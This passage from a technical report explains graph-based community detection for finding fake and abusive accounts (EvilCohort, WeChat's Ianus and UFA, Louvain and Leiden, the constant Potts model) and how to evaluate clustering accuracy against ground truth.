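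The researchers began with one day of data from a large webmail service, on which 21.4 million accounts sent 72.5 million emails. They labelled an account a known spammer if it had sent at least ten emails that day and the service's filter had flagged most of them. This gave 170,427 accounts, of which 103,918 had used more than one IP address. The service usually suspended spammers with a single IP address within a day, while some with many IP addresses lasted a week.

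EvilCohort processes one day at a time:

1. It builds a bipartite graph of accounts and the IP addresses they used.
2. It drops every account that used no more than s addresses, where s is a threshold that the service chooses.
3. It projects the graph onto the remaining accounts. The weight of a link is the number of addresses that two accounts share.
4. It runs Louvain on the projection and flags the accounts in the resulting communities.

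EvilCohort does not weight addresses by rarity, so a mobile gateway counts as much as a home router. It relies instead on its threshold on shared addresses, because ordinary customers rarely share many. It would miss both operators in the running example, because the gateway is the only address recorded there.

The researchers tried four thresholds:

| s | Accounts flagged | Known spammers among them | Communities | False positive accounts | False positive communities |
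|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 94,874 | 3,133 | 9.1% | 42% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 51,868 | 1,291 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 16,626 | 116 | 1.7% | 41% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 1,247 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Stringhini and colleagues chose s = 10, which kept false positives low but found only about a tenth of the known spammers. At that threshold, 48 of the 116 communities were false positives, but they contained only 433 accounts. False communities averaged nine accounts, compared with about 370 for malicious ones. They suggest that some of the small false communities were computers behind a shared router whose provider kept changing its address. A minimum community size would remove most false communities, along with any small campaigns.

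### What the 10% test hides

Nobody had a complete list of the malicious accounts, so the researchers counted a whole community as malicious if at least 10% of its members were known spammers. They argued that the known spammers were heavy, repeat offenders, so even a small share of them in a group that used the same addresses was a strong sign that the group was malicious.

The test treats every account in a passing community as a correct detection. A community with 37 known spammers and 333 innocent customers would pass and add nothing to the false positive rate. At s = 10, EvilCohort flagged 8,864 accounts that weren't known spammers. The test counts at most 433 of these as mistakes, because the rest were in communities that passed. Some were surely spammers that the service had missed, but the test doesn't measure how many. If all 8,864 were innocent, the true false positive rate would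 be 35% rather than 1.7%.

This also affects the comparison with a simpler rule. Stringhini and colleagues report that flagging every account with ten or more addresses, without looking for communities, gave 32% false positives, and they conclude that EvilCohort reduces false positives by orders of magnitude. But in their first analysis, the 32% are individual accounts that had sent no spam, while EvilCohort's 1.7% are accounts in communities that failed the 10% test.

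A longer run on the same service allows a fairer comparison. Over five months, EvilCohort flagged 1,217,830 accounts in 17,803 communities. By the 10% test, 1.9% of the accounts were false positives. But 502,159 of the flagged accounts, or 41%, had sent no email that the filter marked as spam on the day EvilCohort detected them. That is no better than the simpler rule's 32%, although the two figures cover different periods.

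One of the system's purposes is to find botnet accounts before they send spam. The researchers examined 100 random communities by hand and found signs of automation in every one. In one community, every username consisted of two dictionary words and a four-digit number. In another, a large common set of addresses had suddenly begun to access accounts with a long history of normal use, probably because the accounts had been hijacked. These checks make it likely that most of the communities were connected to abuse, but they don't establish that every member was.

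The researchers also ran EvilCohort on eight days of logins to four social networks and found 83 communities with 111,647 accounts, nearly all on the largest network. They had no labels for these accounts, so they looked for behaviour that ordinary users don't show, such as groups of addresses that became active at the same moments. Five communities looked more like ordinary users. Four of them had 15 accounts in total, and the fifth had 5,727. A closer look at the fifth suggested that both the real owners and a botnet were using the accounts. A service would need to reset the passwords of such accounts rather than ban them.

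A botnet's owner can evade EvilCohort by using only one address for each account, but then every ban leaves an infected computer without an account, and an account sits idle whenever its computer goes offline. The system can also flag innocent people who use Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by sending their traffic through a shared set of computers. The addresses of those computers are public, so a service can check for them.

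### WeChat's registration systems

EvilCohort can find accounts only once they are active. The Chinese messaging service WeChat has used similar methods to catch fake accounts at registration. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes its first system, Ianus. According to *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025), Ianus uses attributes that new accounts share, such as an IP address, phone number or device, and anomalies such as a late-night registration or a rare operating system version. A statistical model trained on labelled accounts turns these features into a link weight for each pair of accounts. Ianus then either runs Louvain or adds up each account's link weights.

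WeChat ran Ianus every day. It flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts, and the company's security team found by manual checks that over 96% of the flagged accounts were fake. Such high precision is easier to reach when so many new accounts are fake. If 4% of the 400,000 were mistakes, Ianus wrongly flagged 16,000 real users per million registrations. If it also caught every fake account, there were 616,000 real users in total, and it flagged about 2.6% of them. On a service where only 1% of new accounts are fake, the same error rate would produce nearly 26,000 false positives per million registrations and at most 10,000 correct detections, so precision would be at most about 28%.

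Ianus needed labelled accounts for training, and labels are expensive and go out of date when operators change their methods. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling Fake Accounts at the Time of Registration*, introduced UFA, a system that works without them. As Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe it, UFA has five steps:

1. It builds a bipartite graph of new accounts and their registration features, such as IP addresses and device fingerprints.
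2. It gives every account and every feature an anomaly score, based on how far it departs from normal patterns of registration.
3. It spreads the scores along the edges with an algorithm called linearised belief propagation. Over several rounds, suspicious features raise the scores of the accounts that have them, and suspicious accounts raise the scores of their features.
4. It links accounts whose registrations are highly similar.
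5. It runs Louvain on the resulting graph and looks for densely connected communities, which it treats as fake.

The scores measure how suspicious a value is rather than how rare, which could help with large campaigns, where rarity weights do badly. In UFA, a phone number that a hundred new accounts share could get a high score, because real people don't normally register that way. However, if an operator registers hundreds of accounts through a mobile gateway, the gateway's score may rise, and with it the scores of all the innocent customers who registered through it that day.

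Registration data also can't reveal what an account does later. *On Detecting Growing-Up Behaviors of Malicious Accounts in Privacy-Centric Mobile Social Networks* (2021) studied WeChat accounts that behave normally at first to build a good record and join a campaign later. The researchers built graphs from the accounts' first week of activity, including their IP addresses and actions. In a set of about 440,000 accounts, their system found over 82% of those that later joined a campaign, with 90% precision. Earlier methods, including EvilCohort and SynchroTrap, found about half as many at similar precision.

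Another Chinese company, the classified-advertising site 58.com, adapted these methods by linking users by phone number, IP address and device, according to BestHub's *Unsupervised Community Detection for Black‑Market Identification Using the Louvain Algorithm*. Plain Louvain produced large communities that mixed suspicious users with many normal ones, so analysts split them up by cutting the weak links between communities. In one suspicious group, over 95% of the sampled accounts were malicious. In daily use, after further filters on size and link weight, average accuracy was above 70%, so more than a quarter of the identifications may still have been wrong.

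*Graph-Based Unsupervised Model for Detecting Malicious Account Clusters in Registration Risk Control*, from the travel company Ctrip, describes a system that does not use Louvain. It scores accounts and features much as UFA does, then links two accounts if the scores of their shared features add up to more than a threshold. Ctrip sets the threshold by raising it step by step until the size of the largest connected component becomes stable. The system then flags any component above a minimum size, typically 10 to 30 users. Louvain adds little if a strict threshold already separates the groups, as it did in the running example. It is more useful when a threshold high enough to separate the groups would also remove many correct links.

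## Leiden community detection and the choice of resolution

Louvain can return a community that is internally disconnected. This happens when an account that holds a community together moves to another one and the accounts it connected stay behind. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) gives an example with seven nodes, which we can treat as accounts 0 to 6. The example uses a simpler score than modularity. An account's score in a group is the total weight of its links to the other members, minus 1/7 for each other member.

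Account 0 has links of weight 2 to accounts 1 and 4. Account 1 has links of weight 1 to accounts 2 and 3, and account 4 has links of weight 1 to accounts 5 and 6. Louvain has put all seven accounts in one community. Five other accounts, each with a link of weight 1 to account 0, then form their own community.

| Account | Gain from staying | Gain from joining the new community |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 6/7 ≈ 3.14 | 5 − 5/7 ≈ 4.29 |
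| 1 or 4, after 0 has left | 2 − 5/7 ≈ 1.29 | 2 − 6/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| 2, 3, 5 or 6, after 0 has left | 1 − 5/7 ≈ 0.29 | no links |

Account 0 leaves and the other six stay, although no link now connects accounts 1, 2 and 3 to accounts 4, 5 and 6. Splitting the community in two would raise the score by 9/7, because the score would no longer penalise the nine unlinked pairs. But Louvain moves only one account at a time, and no single move raises the score. Once it collapses the community into one node, it can no longer split it.

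A reviewer would find no evidence joining the two halves of such a cluster. Running Louvain again from its own result tends to make the problem worse, because the new run starts by moving single accounts, and some of those are bridges that connect parts of a cluster.

### How Leiden works

Traag and colleagues designed the Leiden algorithm to fix this. It repeats three phases:

1. Local moves. Accounts move one at a time to the community with the largest gain, as in Louvain. After every account has had a turn, Leiden revisits only those whose neighbours have moved, which saves a lot of time.
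2. Refinement. Inside each community, Leiden starts again with every account alone and merges accounts into subgroups. A merge must not lower the score, and both sides must be well connected to the rest of the community. Leiden chooses among the allowed merges at random, favouring larger gains, because always taking the largest can put the best division out of reach.
3. Aggregation. Each subgroup becomes a node in a smaller graph. Subgroups from the same community start the next round together, but they can now move separately.

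In the example, merging the two halves would always lower the score because they share no links. Refinement therefore keeps them in different subgroups, and the next round can separate them.

An analyst can run the whole algorithm again from its own result, and each such run is an iteration. Traag and colleagues prove guarantees for three stages of this process:

| Stage | Guarantee | Louvain | Leiden |
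|---|---|---|---|
| After every iteration | No merger of two whole communities would raise the score | yes | yes |
| | Every community is connected | no | yes |
| After an iteration that changes nothing | No move of a single account would raise the score | yes | yes |
| | Every community divides into two well-connected parts, neither of which is better off alone, and the same holds within each part | no | yes |
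| After enough iterations | No part of a community would be better off on its own | no | yes |
| | No set of accounts within a community would be better off elsewhere | no | yes |

An analyst who runs Leiden once gets only the first two guarantees. Leiden took almost 80 iterations to reach one that changed nothing on a network of computer science co-authors, and over 750 on a citation network.

The researchers also measured how often Louvain produces badly connected or disconnected communities on six real networks. They counted a community as badly connected if Leiden, run on that community alone, could split it and raise modularity. After one iteration of Louvain, 23% of communities were badly connected in a network of Amazon products, 16% in a network of co-authors and 14% in a network of British web pages. Usually about 1% of communities were disconnected. Further iterations raised the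 disconnected share to 16% in the co-author network and the badly connected share to 25% in the Amazon network.

Leiden produced no disconnected communities, but its first iteration produced more badly connected ones than Louvain's. It did better from the second iteration on, so it is worth running for at least two iterations. Its first iteration was about 2 to 20 times faster than Louvain's.

### Connected by a single link

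A connected community can still depend on very few links to stay connected. In *Well-Connected Communities in Real-World and Synthetic Networks*, Park, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2023) ran Leiden with modularity on a citation network of 75 million publications. Removing a single link would split 98.7% of the 2,184 resulting clusters in two. This figure may overstate the problem, because it includes any large, dense cluster that has even one publication attached by a single link.

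Their remedy, the Connectivity Modifier, finds the smallest set of links whose removal would split a cluster. If that set has log₁₀ n links or fewer, where n is the number of nodes in the cluster, the program removes them and clusters the pieces again. A cluster of 1,000 nodes must therefore stay connected after losing any three links. After this treatment, no version of the Leiden clustering covered more than 68.7% of the publications. *Using Stochastic Block Models for Community Detection* (2025) describes a related method that makes the cuts without clustering the pieces again.

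This test would work poorly on a projected account graph. The gateway's 998 innocent customers are all linked to one another, so separating even one of them from the rest means cutting 997 links, and they would easily pass as a group. They would fail if the test counted attribute values instead of links, because removing g1 alone disconnects them all. The default settings also discard clusters with ten or fewer members, so they would discard both operators in the running example.

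### The resolution limit

Leiden searches better than Louvain, but when it is used to maximize modularity, it is still limited by a flaw in that measure. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that the division with the highest modularity can merge small groups that are plainly separate.

Suppose two groups have a total link weight of w between them, and the k values of their accounts add up to K₁ and K₂. Merging them adds w/m to modularity and subtracts K₁K₂/(2m²), the extra weight expected by chance. Modularity therefore rises if

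w > K₁K₂/(2m)

The weight expected by chance between two groups has the graph's total weight, m, in its denominator. As a service grows, this expected weight shrinks for any two small groups, until even a trivial link exceeds it.

In the running example, K₁ is about 10 for accounts A to D, K₂ is about 5 for E to G, and the gateway link between D and E weighs 0.001. If we ignore the other gateway links, merging the two operators increases modularity once m exceeds about 25,000. The example's 10,000 accounts have a total weight of about 508, so a service with the same pattern of sharing would reach this threshold at roughly half a million accounts.

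As the graph grows, the gateway's other customers become a problem sooner. D's links to them have a total weight of about 1, and their k values sum to 998, so modularity favours merging A through D with them once m exceeds about 5,500, or at around 110,000 accounts.

Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 groups, each with five members who are all linked to one another. A single link connects each group to the next. The 30 groups have a modularity of 0.876, but joining neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888. They calculate that two equal groups, each with one link to the other and one to the rest of the graph, can merge if each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links, where m is the number of links in the whole graph. In a graph with 25 million links of weight 1, that threshold is about 3,500. Two unrelated campaigns of 84 accounts each could then end up in one community,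 even if every pair of accounts within each campaign had a link.

They recommend checking each community for smaller ones, for example by running the algorithm on it alone. If we do this with A to G, m falls to 7.5 and the threshold for merging rises from 0.001 to 3.3, so the two operators separate again. It is less clear when to stop, because maximizing modularity can split even random graphs into communities.

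Another approach is to multiply the chance term by a resolution parameter, γ, which raises the threshold to γK₁K₂/(2m). Higher values give more and smaller communities. But the threshold still depends on m, so a service that doubles in size has to double γ to keep the threshold the same. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) found that low values of γ merge small groups and high values split large ones, and that no value avoids both if group sizes vary widely. This problem is likely to affect misuse campaigns, which range from a handful of accounts to many thousands.

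### The constant Potts model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed a score that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. In the constant Potts model, a group of n accounts with internal link weight W contributes

W − γn(n − 1)/2

The second term charges γ for every pair of accounts in the group. Merging groups of n₁ and n₂ accounts creates n₁n₂ new pairs, so the score rises only if

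w > γn₁n₂

With γ = 0.1, the bar for merging A to D with E to G is 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2. The gateway link of 0.001 is far below it, whether the service has 10,000 accounts or 10 billion. The two operators would have to share about 1,200 such gateways before they merged. (The example of the disconnected community used the same score with γ = 1/7.)

By Traag and colleagues' strict definition, a score has no resolution limit if any subset of the communities in a graph's best division is also the best division of the subgraph containing only those communities. The constant Potts model meets this definition, but modularity does not meet it for any γ.

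Here is the best division of the running example under Newman's weights as γ rises:

| γ | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|
| below 0.00025 | all 1,005 accounts together |
| 0.00025 to 0.00033 | A to D; E, F and G with the 998 customers |
| 0.00033 to 0.001 | A to D; E to G; the 998 customers |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | A to D; E to G |
| 0.5 to 0.67 | A to D; E and F |
| above 0.67 | A to D also begins to break up |

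At resolutions between 0.001 and 0.5, the result is exactly right. The innocent customers no longer form a community, because the link between each pair has a weight of 0.001, which is less than the penalty for grouping them.

The same rule can break up a real campaign. In the earlier example of an operator with 101 accounts on one card, each link weighs 0.01, so with γ = 0.1 the constant Potts model leaves every account on its own. At that setting, no value shared by more than 11 users can form a community by itself, so γ works much like a cap on degree. Lowering γ below 0.01 would recover the campaign, but it would also group 101 innocent people behind one office address into a community. The service would need to discount cards less steeply than addresses.

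Park and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their citation network. As they lowered γ from 0.5 to 0.0001, the share of publications in clusters of at least 11 rose from 6% to 99%, but more of the clusters depended on very few links.

### Choosing γ

No formula gives the right γ in advance. An analyst can try many values and look for a plateau, a wide range over which the best division stays the same. Traag, Krings and Van Dooren (2013), in *Significant Scales in Community Structure*, prove that if a division is best at two values of γ, it is also best at every value between them. The analyst can therefore test the two ends of a range and skip the middle if the same division is best at both. In the running example, the correct division's plateau spans a factor of 500 in γ, though real data are rarely so clear.

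A graph can have more than one plateau. The researchers built a network of ten groups of 100 nodes, each made up of five smaller groups of 20, and found one plateau for each level. In an account graph, one plateau might correspond to batches of accounts that an operator registered together and another to the operator's whole campaign.

A second method for choosing γ is to run the algorithm several times with different random seeds. If runs at one value of γ group the accounts differently, the groups at that value are probably not real. Biologists face the same problem when they use Leiden to sort cells into types. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* compared runs with five random seeds. On simple datasets, setting the resolution too high made the groups vary more between runs, because the algorithm was splitting real groups at random.

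*scICER* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. It runs Leiden repeatedly at each resolution and measures the average similarity of the results, where 1 means identical. It accepts a result if the inconsistency coefficient, 1 divided by that average, is at most 1.005.

Stable groups can still be wrong. In one of their datasets, the program found six stable clusters, but the known cell types showed that one cluster combined several kinds of T cell. Running the program on that cluster alone separated two groups. Rare cell types were harder to isolate. In a human pancreas dataset, the clusters captured about 92% of the cells of types that made up less than 1% of the total, but precision was only 18.5%, so most of the cells grouped with them were of other types. A small campaign among many customers could have the same problem. The running example also has a stable but wrong result,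 because any γ below 0.00025 puts all 1,005 accounts in one group every time.

Labelled cases are therefore the best guide if the service has them. Investigators can take past campaigns whose operators they know and choose a γ that keeps each one together without joining it to others. For the constant Potts model, they can calculate the limits on γ directly. Account G has a total link weight of 1 to E and F, or 0.5 per pair, so G drops out of the group when γ exceeds 0.5. Past cases are a biased sample, however, because they include only campaigns that earlier methods found.

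### A comparison on over-merged components

The web identity study by Wang and colleagues also tested Louvain and Leiden on its 28 hand-labelled components, using half for tuning and half for evaluation. It compared them with its own method and with MetaLink, which uses Louvain communities to score each link for error.

The method assumes that one database rarely has two names for the same thing, so a component with two names from one database probably has a wrong link somewhere between them. A solver searches for links whose removal would separate as many of these conflicting pairs as possible while keeping most other links.

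To score the results, Wang and colleagues defined a measure called Ω, which is at most 1. It falls when a group mixes different things and when identifiers for one thing end up in different groups. If we apply it to accounts A to G, the correct division scores 1, one merged group scores 0.51 and seven separate accounts score 0.29. These are the results on the evaluation half:

| Method | Links removed | Precision | Recall | Ω |
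|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain, resolution 1 | 43,610 | 4.2% | 66.0% | 0.08 |
| Leiden | 2,783 | 6.8% | 32.3% | 0.44 |
| MetaLink, stricter threshold | 99 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.64 |
| Unique names, version with the highest Ω | 634 | 10.1% | 5.4% | 0.67 |

Precision here is the share of removed links that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong links that the method removed. Louvain had the highest recall, but only because it broke the components into many pieces. Leiden broke them up much less. The dedicated method had the highest precision of the four, but about nine in ten of the links it removed were not known to be wrong, and it missed nearly 95% of the wrong ones.

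The Ω values overstate how well cautious methods work. MetaLink removed only 99 links, almost none of them wrong, and still came close to the top score. Wrong links were rare to begin with, and the researchers could confirm none in 11 of the 28 components, so a method could score well by removing almost no links.

The gap between Louvain and Leiden is also surprisingly wide, because the two algorithms reached modularity scores within about 2% of each other on the networks that Traag and colleagues tested. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the software was set up. The general algorithms finished all 28 components within 40 seconds, while the dedicated method took up to 27 minutes for the evaluation half alone.

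### Bipartite graphs

Modularity also has a version for the account-attribute graph itself, which puts accounts and attribute values into communities together. Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, compares each edge with the number that chance would put between account i and value j:

kᵢdⱼ/m

Here kᵢ is the number of values the account used, dⱼ is the number of accounts that used the value, and m is the number of edges in the graph. In the running example, D used three values, the gateway has 1,000 users, and the graph has 1,015 edges. The number of edges expected by chance between D and the gateway is 3 × 1,000/1,015 ≈ 2.96. There is only one, so grouping them lowers the score. The number expected between D and fingerprint f1 is 0.009, so their one edge counts almost in full.

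Bipartite modularity handles the gateway without rarity weights, but m, the number of edges, is again in the denominator. So once the graph has more than about 21,000 edges, merging accounts A to D and their shared values with the gateway and its customers increases bipartite modularity.

### Keeping communities up to date

New accounts and links arrive constantly, and running Leiden from scratch each time can be too slow. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Leiden Communities in Large Dynamic Graphs*, report that ByteDance detects anomalies using a graph with 100 million nodes and 2 billion edges, on which a full run causes a delay of several hours.

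The HIT-Leiden algorithm, which ByteDance has deployed, stores the communities and subgroups from every level of the previous run. When links change, it updates only the affected parts of this hierarchy. It was up to five orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods for updating Leiden, including one from 2025 that still processed the whole graph for each batch of changes.

The modularity of the updated communities stayed within 0.01 of the other methods' results. But two divisions with the same modularity can group an account with different people, and Lin and colleagues didn't report how often the update put a node in a different community than a full run did. A service that bans accounts based on their cluster would need to check this on its own data.

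## Measuring whether the clusters are right

We know who controls each account in the running example, so we can score any grouping. In the correct grouping, accounts A to D form one cluster, E to G form another, and every other account is on its own.

### Pairwise scores, B-cubed and purity

Pairwise precision is the share of pairs in the same cluster that have the same operator. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs with the same operator that are in the same cluster. If we merge A to G into one cluster, it contains 21 pairs, nine of which share an operator, so precision is 9/21, or 0.43. No pair that shares an operator is split, so recall is 1.

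B-cubed gives each account its own score and then averages them:

precision of account i = (accounts in i's cluster with i's operator) / (all accounts in i's cluster)

recall of account i = (accounts in i's cluster with i's operator) / (all accounts of i's operator)

The counts include account i itself. In the merged cluster, A to D each have a precision of 4/7 and E to G each have 3/7, so the average is

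(4 × 4/7 + 3 × 3/7) / 7 = 25/49 ≈ 0.51

*A fast and integrative algorithm for clustering performance evaluation* (2021) averages over items in this way. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each true cluster equal weight, which makes the score 0.50.

Purity is the share of accounts that belong to the most common operator in their cluster. Here, four of the seven accounts do, so purity is 0.57. *CESI* (2019) also uses a stricter measure, the share of clusters that contain only one operator, which would be 0 here.

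| Grouping | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D; E to G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A to D; E and F; G alone | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| A to G together | 0.43 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.57 |
| All 1,005 accounts together | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.004 |
| A to G each alone | no pairs | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |

Putting every account in one cluster gives perfect recall because it separates no true pairs, so judging a method by recall alone favors this result. Purity has the opposite fault, since it is perfect when every account is in its own cluster.

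Kardes, Konidena and colleagues matched different names for the same company in *Graph-based Approaches for Organization Entity Resolution in MapReduce*. Their classifier for pairs of names had 97% precision and 63% recall. Taking connected components raised recall to 98% but cut precision to 64%. Many studies combine the two figures into F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. Here F1 rose only from 76% to 77%, although the two sets of results would have had very different consequences for anyone using them.

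### Why one large cluster can dominate

A cluster of n accounts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so large clusters count for far more than small ones in pairwise scores. Suppose a service correctly groups 1,000 campaigns of ten accounts each and produces the giant cluster of 1,005. The campaigns supply 45,000 correct pairs and the giant cluster supplies 504,510, nearly all wrong. Pairwise precision is about 8%, although 91% of the accounts are in a perfect cluster and B-cubed precision is 91%.

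A large correct cluster can hide mistakes in the same way. If a service correctly groups one campaign of 1,000 accounts but also makes 500 clusters of two unrelated accounts each, pairwise precision is 99.9%, even though 500 of the 501 clusters are wrong.

Lauren and colleagues avoid this by picking one record at random from each cluster and comparing the others only with that one. A cluster of 100 then contributes 99 comparisons instead of 4,950. In the example with 1,000 campaigns, precision would be about 90%.

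B-cubed is sensitive to which accounts we include, although *OC-AND* (2026) describes it as robust to differences in cluster size. The giant cluster scores 0.001 in the table. If we also count the 8,995 customers who share nothing with anyone, each is correctly alone and scores 1, which raises the average to 0.90. Pairwise precision doesn't change, because lone accounts form no pairs. A service that uses B-cubed should leave out accounts that are alone in both the true grouping and its own.

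### Three different questions

A cluster can be right or wrong about whether its accounts have one operator, whether they break the rules, and whether they make up the whole campaign. For example, accounts A to G could all break the rules but have two unrelated operators.

| Cluster | One operator? | Do all the accounts break the rules? | Is a whole campaign inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | yes | yes | yes |
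| E and F | yes | yes | no, G is missing |
| A to G | no | yes | yes, two of them |
| Twelve accounts that a company runs for its staff | yes | no | there is no campaign |

If the two operators were working together, A to G would be exactly one campaign. The cluster's pairwise precision would be 1 measured against campaigns but still 0.43 measured against operators.

Studies often test one of these questions and draw conclusions about another. Facebook's reviewers checked whether the accounts SynchroTrap caught were malicious, and EvilCohort's 10% test also concerned only abuse. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) compared 20 methods on 26 influence operations that Twitter had identified. Some methods got high precision by returning clusters of one or a few accounts, so the researchers designed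 a measure that ignores lone accounts and gives more weight to clusters with many accounts from the operation. This measure would give a perfect score to the merged cluster of A to G, because all seven break the rules, and also to a method that found one correct pair and clustered no other accounts.

The labels often don't identify operators. Silva and colleagues note that a platform's list of accounts in an operation doesn't specify which of them coordinated with each other. Coordination doesn't imply a violation either. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives online fans as an example of harmless coordination. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls the accounts its algorithm detected "coordinated" but not "inauthentic" because the data couldn't establish whether they were genuine.

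### Where the right answers come from

To score real clusters, a service needs some accounts whose true grouping it knows. Researchers call these known groupings ground truth, and every source of them has a bias.

Past bans are the easiest source of ground truth, but they are biased towards the links that earlier systems used. Suppose an operator has 100 accounts, and the service banned 60 of them after an old system linked their payment cards. A new system that links devices finds 90 of the 100, including 50 of the banned accounts. If we treat the bans as ground truth, only those 50 count as correct, so the new system scores 56% precision and 83% recall, while the old system scores 100% on both. Yet all 90 accounts belong to the operator, and the new system found 50% more of them than the old one. Deleted accounts are an even worse guide. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan criticise a study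 that assumed deleted accounts were fake, because real people also close accounts and sophisticated fakes can survive for a long time.

A confession or a criminal case can provide much better evidence of who controlled the accounts, especially if police recover the operator's own list of logins. But these cases cover only operators who got caught, who are probably the less careful ones. Prosecutors may name only the accounts they need to prove their case, so a correct cluster could appear to contain many false members. Charges are also only accusations until a court has decided the case.

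Manual review can cover any account, but reviewers usually see the same evidence as the algorithm. If a payment card shared by an office misleads the algorithm, it may mislead them too. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) had two people independently find all the patents of 100 inventors by correcting the existing system's clusters. The researchers warn that this favours the existing system, because the reviewers were unlikely to notice every error and any they missed were counted as correct.

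Some accounts are known to belong together, such as those a company registers for its staff. These labels are reliable, but the accounts' owners have no reason to hide, so their accounts are easier to group than an operator's. In the South African laboratory data that Lauren and colleagues used, only 15% of records had an identifier that could serve as ground truth, and the researchers had to correct for the ways those records were unusual.

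A service can also test its clustering by planting accounts itself. Guo and colleagues added invented reviewers to real Amazon review histories, so they knew which accounts were in the group. When they spread the fake reviews over many accounts, their method ranked a planted account above an ordinary one 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When they concentrated the same reviews on fewer accounts, the figure rose to about 80%. The result of such a test therefore depends heavily on how much its designers expect real operators to reuse accounts.

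### Small samples hide false links

Even perfect labels can give a misleading score if they cover few accounts. If we know only that A to D belong together and score the giant cluster on those four accounts, its precision is 100%. If we also have labels for E to G, the precision drops to 43%. Its true precision is 0.002%, because almost all the false links are to customers outside the sample.

Binette, York and colleagues showed this with a grouping whose true precision was 52%. When they sampled true clusters and calculated precision only among the sampled records, the estimates were usually close to 100% and never below 80%. Correcting for the sampling method removed nearly all the bias.

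The method in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* starts by picking a record at random. Reviewers remove the records that don't belong in its cluster and search the database for any that are missing. If they picked D from the giant cluster, they would find 1,001 accounts that don't belong and none missing. This is efficient because once reviewers have the complete true cluster, they also know that no record inside it matches any record outside it. In a database of 1,000,010 records, a true cluster of ten gives them 45 matching pairs and 10 million non-matching ones. Operators with many accounts are more likely to enter the sample, so the calculation has to give their clusters less weight.

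Recall is harder to estimate because reviewers can miss the same accounts as the algorithm. Lauren and colleagues give the example of two records for Marie Curie, one under that name and one under Salomea Skłodowska. No field matches, so no clustering algorithm could join them. An operator who gives an account its own card, device, address and prompts creates the same problem, and a reviewer who searches by those attributes won't find the account either. Estimated recall is therefore likely to be too high.

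### Reviewing pairs and comparing versions

Reviewing random pairs from the whole service is almost useless. The running example has nearly 50 million pairs, and only nine share an operator, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 would have about a one in 5,500 chance of seeing any of the nine. Sampling pairs that the system has put together works better. According to Binette, Baek and colleagues, Statistics Canada usually divides pairs by the strength of their link before sampling, and may give the same pair to two or more reviewers. If 180 of 200 randomly sampled pairs are correct, precision is about 90%, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. This measures only precision, because true pairs that the system missed aren't in the sample.

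Pavani and colleagues suggest using such a figure to decide whether connected components are safe to use. In their tests, chaining links worked well when precision before chaining was above 0.9, and on one dataset it raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885. When precision was below 0.5, chaining created huge clusters. But the 0.9 threshold is too low for a large graph. Möser and Narayanan's Bitcoin classifier was wrong far less than 1% of the time, and its links still merged 113 separate services.

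A service that changes its method can first check which clusters changed. Talburt, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results*, count how many old clusters stay the same, merge, split or overlap with several new ones. If the service in the running example started including the gateway, 8,995 clusters would stay the same and 1,000 would merge. These counts don't show which version is right, but the 1,000 merged clusters are an obvious place to start reviewing.

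### Withholding an attribute

Another check is to leave one type of attribute out of the graph, cluster the accounts, and test whether accounts in the same cluster share the missing attribute. Suppose we remove the gateway and withhold the device fingerprint. The cards and content hashes still produce the clusters A to D and E to G, which contain nine pairs of accounts. Three of these pairs (B and C, B and D, and C and D) share a fingerprint. They are the only pairs on the whole service that do, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

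The comparison can be misleading for large clusters. If we keep the gateway, the giant cluster also contains all three pairs that share the fingerprint but only 1% of all pairs, so its members share fingerprints about 100 times as often as random customers do. Yet only three of its 504,510 pairs match. The service should look at the share of matching pairs within a cluster as well as how far that share exceeds the average.

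*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a similar check. The researchers found a cluster of accounts that promoted the same website, then looked at evidence they hadn't used to form it. The accounts had posted identical content within five minutes of one another and used no hashtags.

The withheld attribute must be reasonably independent of the others. Otherwise an office with identical laptops could pass the test, even if every employee had a personal account. A failed test doesn't prove that a cluster is wrong, because a careful operator may use a different device for each account.

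### Comparing with shuffled data

A service can also run the same clustering on shuffled copies of its graph, like those used earlier to test single links. In the running example, the gateway still has 1,000 users in each copy, so a giant cluster appears every time. Finding one in the real data is therefore not evidence of a campaign.

Cluster size isn't a good basis for comparison even without the gateway. If all accounts are equally active, the other five values link five separate groups of two to four accounts in about 99% of shuffled copies, and these groups look much like the real clusters of four and three. The real data differs in how many values the accounts share, with six pairs sharing at least two values, while a shuffled copy almost never has even one such pair.

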